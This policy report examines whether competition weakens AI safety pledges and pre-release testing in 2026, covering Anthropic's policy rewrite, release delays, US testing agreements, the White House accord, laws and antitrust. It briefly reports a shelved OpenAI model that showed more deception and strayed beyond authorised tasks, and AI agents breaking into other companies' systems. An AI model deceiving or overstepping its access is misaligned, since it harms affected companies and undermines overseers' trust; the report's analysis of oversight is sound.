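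The expectation of competition, combined with other problems, was therefore probably a real cause. The strongest rivals in February were OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had both signed the Seoul commitments and had their own safety policies. The case supports the claim that a signatory may weaken its pledge because it fears its competitors, but it is much weaker evidence that companies outside the pledges drove the change.

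### What critics and defenders say

Critics argue that the promise to pause mattered even if Anthropic might have broken it. Williams and Freund note that releasing a model without the required safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. An actual pause would have been a credible warning, because the company would have given something up to make it. If Anthropic instead publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptable and explains why the company will continue anyway, few people will react as they would have to a pause or a broken promise.

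The change also damaged trust. Anthropic had allowed many people to believe that the promise was binding, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on it for important decisions. He calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Other developers might also follow Anthropic's example and weaken their promises without publishing anything in return. The AI Safety Index later found that four leading developers had weakened earlier promises to pause, but this doesn't show that they copied Anthropic.

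Another objection is that if a company can't be careful alone, as Anthropic argued, it should push hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had not pushed as hard as its own reasoning required. Writing in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that a leaked bill drafted by the company was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

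Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its promises and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They thought openly dropping the promise was better than the alternatives they saw, which were to pause and fall behind or to keep the promise and use its exception when the time came.

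Their best argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could have forced it to stop. The new policy makes it easier for the company to be honest about danger. The first Risk Reports offer some support for this argument. Mowshowitz, who had doubted their value, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because the August report revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

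The November filing, in which Anthropic declared that it had met its most serious threshold, adds less support than it seems to, because outsiders had already made the declaration hard to avoid. Five days earlier, METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such information.

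The same filing strengthens the critics' case. The November threshold closely resembles one in the old policy, under which Anthropic would have needed much stronger safeguards or, failing that, would have had to pause or invoke its exception. The public now has better information about the risk, but Anthropic dropped the promise less than nine months before it might have faced that choice.

### Claude Mythos and the cost of waiting

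In April 2026, less than two months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, mainly because of its hacking ability. The company ended the delay about two months later, in June, by releasing Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that it says is built on the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later put the delay at four months. He may have counted from when the model was ready inside the company.

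Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and DeepSeek's V4 that spring. Anthropic also released new products in the meantime, including the less capable Claude Opus 4.7, so its customers didn't have to choose between an old Claude model and a new one from a rival.

Anthropic has published no estimate of lost sales. Its revenue rose by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, which included most of the public wait, and by 45% in the third, after the general release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. With third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, these rates imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue might have risen even faster with Mythos on sale, but the figures show that a company can withhold its best model for months without an obvious commercial setback.

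Other figures from the same article suggest that delays can be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Customers evidently move to new models quickly, though a delay would not lose all of this revenue because many would keep buying the previous model. The research institute Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by only about four months on average, so a one-month delay would use up about a quarter of that lead.

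Gan's contest formula gives a rough estimate of the risk from delaying a release. If one of three equal developers falls four months behind, its chance of market leadership drops from 33% to 27%. The Mythos delay probably had a smaller effect, because Anthropic kept training new models and some organisations had access to Mythos from the start.

According to Amodei, Anthropic decided in the summer of 2022 not to release a powerful model because of its risks. The company had not yet published a safety policy, so no pledge required this restraint. A few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic probably lost a great deal of early attention, and the case is often told as a warning. But the company remained competitive, and four years later it sought a stock market value of up to about $1 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred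 by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Amodei cites Anthropic's record as proof "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less constrained competitors. Neither statement quantifies the effect of those measures on the business. Chief executives tend to present their strategy as a success, and lawyers tend to list risks broadly in a prospectus.

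### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The newsletter Pondero AI said it was new for a developer to stop its own training because of what a model might do, rather than what it had done. OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, then resumed without live internet access.

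Any harm to OpenAI from these training pauses would appear only when later models arrived late or were weaker. Gan's formula suggests the harm was small. Even if the two pauses had set OpenAI back by the full 25 days against two equal rivals, its chance of market leadership would have fallen only from 33.3% to 32.0%.

OpenAI came closer to doing what a testing pledge requires when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the launch because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model had reportedly shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November,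 so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new top model.

Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Any customers OpenAI lost to these models went to another signatory.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, The Wall Street Journal reported. This is consistent with the missing model having hurt sales, but does not show that it did. OpenAI had already cut the price of one leading model by 80% in July, Hürriyet Daily News notes. Cheap open-weight models were also spreading quickly. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, their share of the text processed rose from 13% in April to more than half in August. Anthropic's growth also slowed sharply in the third quarter, after it had ended its Mythos delay. Mowshowitz mentions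 unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI and seasonal demand as possible reasons.

Outsiders do appear to gain customers from this shift to cheaper models. Moonshot, a Chinese developer that has not signed the Seoul commitments, charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. But a low price attracts customers whether or not the leading developers delay their releases for testing.

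OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, since business customers would have noticed such faults. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a launch after bad test results, at least when the faults could also harm its customers. It might not wait as long if the danger were only to other people.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic had kept the right to pause whatever the circumstances, so the decision doesn't show that any of the commitments in the appendix applied.

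It is too early to know how much this pause will hurt Anthropic. The company had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the pause began. Since June it had released a major model about every two months, so at that pace the pause might not delay a launch until January. The pause will become a serious test if a rival releases a clearly better model and Anthropic continues to wait.

| What the company held back | Length of the wait | What rivals released meanwhile | Known cost |
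|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos | About two months after the announcement; four by Amodei's count | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 | No estimate; revenue more than doubled in the second quarter |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks | No direct comparison, as no launch was due | No figure |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5, at about the same time | A "real competitive cost", without a figure |
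| Launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | About a month until its successor | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | No estimate |
| General release of Anthropic's new advanced models | From 30 November, with no known end date | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

### Delays and shortcuts nobody announces

None of these cases shows what the company would have done without a pledge. OpenAI might have shelved an unreliable model anyway, and Anthropic might have withheld Mythos without any written policy. Similarly, no one can know whether Anthropic would have stopped in 2026 if it had left its promise to pause in place, or would have used its exception and carried on.

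The public cases are also unrepresentative, because companies gain a reputation for caution when they announce a pause and so have reason to publicise the ones that look good. Other delays go unannounced. METR's November report revealed that Anthropic had finished training three internal models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October and had not released them. Pondero AI had reported in August that Anthropic had shelved Model 2. The METR report also mentions an unreleased model from 2022, which is consistent with Amodei's story. A developer may keep a model in-house because it is dangerous, because it costs too much to run, or because a better one is nearly ready.

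Shortcuts are even less likely to come to light, because a company that ends a test early to beat a rival has a strong incentive to keep quiet about it. METR spent 11 weeks on its investigation and had unusually deep access, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Competition can thus lead companies to withhold the records that would show how much it affects safety.

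## The 2026 United States agreements and the companies outside them

Government testers see some of what AI companies keep from the public. In 2026 five US developers agreed to let a federal office test their models before release. President Trump also invited developers of the most capable models to show them to security agencies. In September six companies signed an accord at the White House on safety controls. All three arrangements are voluntary, so some companies are outside each one, though not always the same companies.

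### Testing agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have given the Commerce Department's testers early access to their models since 2024. The testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with few or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, and some tests take place in classified settings.

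The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* notes that CAISI has fewer than 200 staff and no legal power to demand a model or block its release, and that companies can withdraw whenever they like. A developer could learn from CAISI that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. The agreements may not delay a developer's release, since CAISI can test a model while the company prepares the launch.

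Companies had a political reason to sign. Tom's Hardware notes that reports of a possible mandatory review had appeared a day earlier. The Next Web suggests that the companies wanted to show they were cooperating before the government required it, but adds that the administration's preference for light regulation makes a requirement less of a threat. If this reading is right, the companies may stay in the agreements for fear of legislation, whatever their rivals do.

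Meta was the main US developer outside these agreements. In late June it was still negotiating with the Commerce Department, and the administration was pressing it to submit its models, according to *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026). However, Apollo Research and other outside testers had examined Meta's Muse Spark model before release, so its absence from the federal agreements is weak evidence of how carefully it tested.

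### How 90 days became 30

Alarm about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos led to the executive order of June 2026. Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but cancelled because it would "get in the way of" US competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He was worried about the race with China. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly raised objections with him in person.

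The draft executive order gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

By the earlier estimates from Gan's contest formula, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 removed about two thirds of what an outsider would gain if two equal rivals waited the full period. A further cut to 14 days would have made little difference.

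The shorter window is good evidence that fear of competition can weaken a safety arrangement before anyone joins it. The feared competitors were Chinese companies, though no US developer had yet lost a customer to them because of the order. But companies like to launch early even when they have no close rivals, so the lobbying for a shorter window may not have been only about China.

The order leaves developers free to grant less than 30 days, or no access at all. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. Under the text published by the White House, the window ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together, and not at the public release, as news reports often suggest. The public may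 therefore have to wait longer than 30 days. For example, if the government has a model for 30 days and trusted partners then have it for two weeks, the public gets it 44 days after the government did. The developer can run its own tests during that time, so the added delay may be much shorter.

The order also covers only some of the dangers that companies promised to test for. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models". A model that hacks poorly but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under the separate agreements.

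### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order left the details to a framework, which officials completed by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a briefing three days later. At the briefing, officials told the companies they would not publish the framework, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

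The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether a company took part. OpenAI said that it had submitted its Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive". But there is no public list of participants, so it is hard to tell which companies are outside the framework.

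The secrecy weakens one of a company's main reasons to wait, the expectation that its rivals will wait too. A developer that gives the government 30 days cannot tell whether its rival has done the same. If it assumes the rival gave less, it has a reason to offer less next time.

Secrecy may also keep companies out of the framework. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that were not at the briefing would stay out because they knew too little about it. Such companies may be willing to wait for a review. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework. Publication would at least let these companies make an informed choice.

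### Releases that waited

The clearest delay came on 26 June, before the framework existed, when OpenAI put off the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks and warned that such close government involvement should not become permanent.

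Anthropic, OpenAI's strongest rival, could not take advantage that day. On 12 June the government had used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Anthropic switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for everyone in response, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. On 26 June the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5, the version for general use, was still unavailable. Anthropic may have gained some customers from OpenAI if Fable 5 came back before GPT-5.6 reached the public, but neither company has published figures that would show this.

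OpenAI's delay is also weak evidence about voluntary pledges. The government had forced a competitor's best products off the market two weeks earlier, so its request to OpenAI was hard to refuse. There is no documented case from these federal arrangements of an outside company winning a market because a participant was waiting for a review.

### What company leaders and staff say

People inside the companies nevertheless say that no developer can slow down for long by itself. The employees who signed the July 2026 open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask their own employers to slow down first.

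Amodei's September proposal for adequate safety time and embedded evaluators likewise applied to all developers, not just Anthropic. OpenAI's call for shared standards that month and a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind earlier in the year reflected the same view. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, preferred to start with voluntary commitments that the whole industry could accept.

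These leaders know better than any outsider how much a delay would hurt their companies. But the claim is convenient for them, because it makes their own speed a problem for governments to solve. Their conduct doesn't fully support it either, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work or releases in 2026 without waiting for competitors to do the same. A leading company will probably accept a short delay alone, which is usually all that a round of pre-release testing requires, but not an open-ended one.

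### Do the leaders want to burden smaller rivals?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because smaller competitors would find them harder to follow. Sacks accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The secret framework strengthened this suspicion. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. In Semafor's report, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

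The economic argument is sound within its limits, because much of the cost of a review does not depend on a company's size. For example, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises clients that developers may need staff with security clearances. If such a team costs $3 million a year, it takes 0.006% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 6% at one with $50 million.

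Most small developers have no model that hacks well enough to need a review, so the rule would not burden them. The releases the government held up in June came from the leading companies, and parts of the industry lobbied for a shorter window. A large company can want a rule for safety reasons and still profit from it, so its motives matter less than whether the rule burdens companies whose models could not do the harm in question, and whether a newcomer can find out what the rule requires. The framework does reasonably well on the first point but badly on the second.

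If the critics are right, companies outside the agreements could be worse off than participants. Levi and colleagues expect that companies refusing to take part will have more trouble winning government contracts, obtaining federal cybersecurity resources and becoming trusted partners with early access to other developers' models. A US developer that skips the review to launch a month earlier could lose more from these disadvantages than it earns from the extra month.

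### The White House accord

By September the companies had disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* that Zuckerberg discussed an industry accord with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, then circulated a draft. Six executives signed the accord with Trump at a White House lunch on 29 September: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

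The accord has four layers of control, set out in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do, whether they behave as intended and whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the safeguards.
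4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reports of both groups of reviewers.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which could later become law. The accord has no penalties or timetable, and it does not require anyone to delay a release. It also does not limit the speed of development, so it would not slow the race in Gan's model. According to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Johnson called the accord voluntary and Trump called it "morally" binding. Asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump said that the chief executives loved America.

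Outside auditors could still find a weak safeguard that a company's own staff had missed or preferred not to mention. But they report to the company's board, so they would not reassure competitors in the way Fudenberg and Koh have in mind for outside evaluators.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data analysis software company Palantir attended the lunch but did not sign the accord. It would not have delayed any of their products, and staying out saved them at most the cost of auditors and committees, so their decision is not evidence that they wanted a competitive advantage.

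A company can be an outsider to one arrangement and a signatory of another:

| Company | Seoul commitments | Federal testing agreement | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not by late June 2026 | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Not one of the five | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Not one of the five | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No |
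| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Microsoft allows the government to test its models before release, which affects safety at launch more directly than anything in the accord. Counting signatures on the newest document is therefore a poor way to judge which companies are careful.

### What different outsiders could gain

A US company with a model close to the best could gain the most from a rival's delay, because it can immediately sell to the same customers. This advantage lasts as long as the review, perhaps a month. But such a company also risks the most if it displeases the government. Meta's experience in June suggests that a large US developer cannot stay outside the agreements unnoticed, and it could then lose federal contracts. A start-up without federal customers risks less, but it would first have to build a model that rivals the leaders'.

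Chinese developers are regulated by a different government and have not been invited to join the US framework. They can release models while US companies wait, and they usually charge less. But US export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy, which makes it harder for them to match the best US models and serve large numbers of customers. Chinese law also requires them to complete security assessments, and some foreign governments and businesses refuse to use their models because they worry about data and political influence.

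Washington's unpredictability may help Chinese developers more than testing does. In August five Democratic senators warned Trump that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on US models would make Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more dependable, according to ARY News' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026). A company in Germany that relied on Fable 5 in June lost access without warning. It can plan for a 30-day delay it knows about in advance, but not for an export order that removes a product it already uses. The senators therefore wanted Congress to make testing permanent by law, so that it would at least follow known rules.

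Open-weight developers include Chinese, American and European companies. Their customers can run a model on their own computers, so a government order can't switch it off. This appeals to buyers who remember June, but the developers lose some revenue because other companies can sell access to the same model. Open-weight models also usually trail the best closed ones by a few months. A model that far behind may not be good enough at hacking to count as a covered frontier model, in which case releasing it doesn't bypass federal review.

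Once an open-weight model reaches the threshold, the federal framework fits it poorly. A closed developer can release a model to a few trusted partners, watch what happens and then widen access. An open-weight developer can let the government test the model first, but it cannot withdraw the copies after publication. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for open-weight models, but officials mostly left their developers out of the preview.

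### Laws in California, New York and Europe

Laws can bind companies that would not sign a pledge. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law is similar. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents or face fines.

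These thresholds address part of the complaint about burdens on small companies, but by design they also exempt some developers. A small company with an extremely capable model avoids the main duties, and a developer whose better algorithms let it reach the frontier with less computing power could avoid the laws altogether. A Chinese company with no offices or assets in the United States may be legally covered, but a state would struggle to collect a fine from it. Because the laws set no minimum testing time, the companies they cover can still gain on each other by testing less.

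The European Union's AI Act reaches further, binding companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe wherever they are based, with significant penalties for breaking the rules, as Levi and colleagues note. The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risks, including open-weight ones. The Act presumes such risks when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The accompanying code of practice sets a minimum of 20 business days for most outside evaluations, which is the closest thing to a common testing time. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in another way that they comply with the Act.

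The Act does not cover companies that don't sell in Europe, and those that do can launch there later than elsewhere. Suppose one developer spends four weeks testing a model before releasing it anywhere, while its rival launches in the United States at once and in Europe four weeks later. The rival gives up only four weeks of European sales. The Act would remove the rival's advantage only if the careful developer split its launch too, and then customers outside Europe would get less-tested models from both.

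### Federal bills

Congress had passed no law on frontier testing by early December 2026, but members had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
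|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models, and allows limits on the growth of capabilities |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a common rule on release. If every developer needs approval to sell an advanced model in the United States, none can gain by skipping the tests. The regulator would still have to review models at a similar pace for everyone, since a developer that waits ten weeks for approval is at a disadvantage to one that waits four. The SAFE AI Act could also limit the speed of training, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If OpenAI kept to the interval between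 GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, it would produce eight more models in that time.

US legislation cannot stop a Chinese company from selling to customers in Brazil or Indonesia while US developers wait for approval. It can also do little about a foreign open-weight model that Americans have already downloaded, although it could stop US cloud companies from offering the model. These gaps matter less while US developers have a lead of several months. Any proposal that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

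### Permission to slow down together

Developers that didn't want to wait for legislation could agree among themselves to delay new models. But US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a promise by three developers to hold back every new model for six weeks could look like a cartel's promise to limit supply. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected the argument that competition was the problem.

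Companies have more freedom to develop technical standards together. A shared list of tests is much less likely to cause legal trouble than a shared launch date, and the regular meetings under the White House accord could produce such a list. But it would relieve less competitive pressure, because each company could still rush through the tests to finish first.

The government could clear a stronger agreement under antitrust law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, though private parties could still sue. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this option for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could also exempt safety agreements between AI developers from antitrust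 law.

With such protection, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could sign a binding contract that took effect only if all three joined. They are each other's closest rivals, so it would remove much of the pressure on each to shorten its tests. It would not bind Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer unless they chose to sign. Regulators would have to limit the contract carefully, because three market leaders allowed to coordinate their launches might be tempted to coordinate their prices too.

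### Agreements between countries

Only governments can bring Chinese and US developers under the same rule, and the US government began the year opposed to doing so. At a summit in India in February, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, rejected global governance of AI in favour of national sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By November Trump was more open to a shared rule. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, after talks with President Xi, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

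A treaty between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that could profit from a US delay. With only two parties, retaliation would also be a believable threat. If China let its developers release untested models, the United States could let its own do the same. In Barrett's analysis, retaliation loses its force in larger groups.

Inspection would be the main difficulty with a limit on training, because each government would need to see inside the other's data centres and might learn commercial or military secrets there. The United States would also give up some of its lead. A treaty that covered only testing before release would be easier to check, because releases are public and inspectors would need to examine only the tests, but it would not cover models that a company or an army uses in secret.

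Developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France, would remain outside unless their governments joined. The United States and China could press those governments to join by closing their own markets to untested models, much as the Montreal Protocol provides for trade restrictions against countries that stay out. But a treaty would come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and any developer could build on those copies without asking either government.
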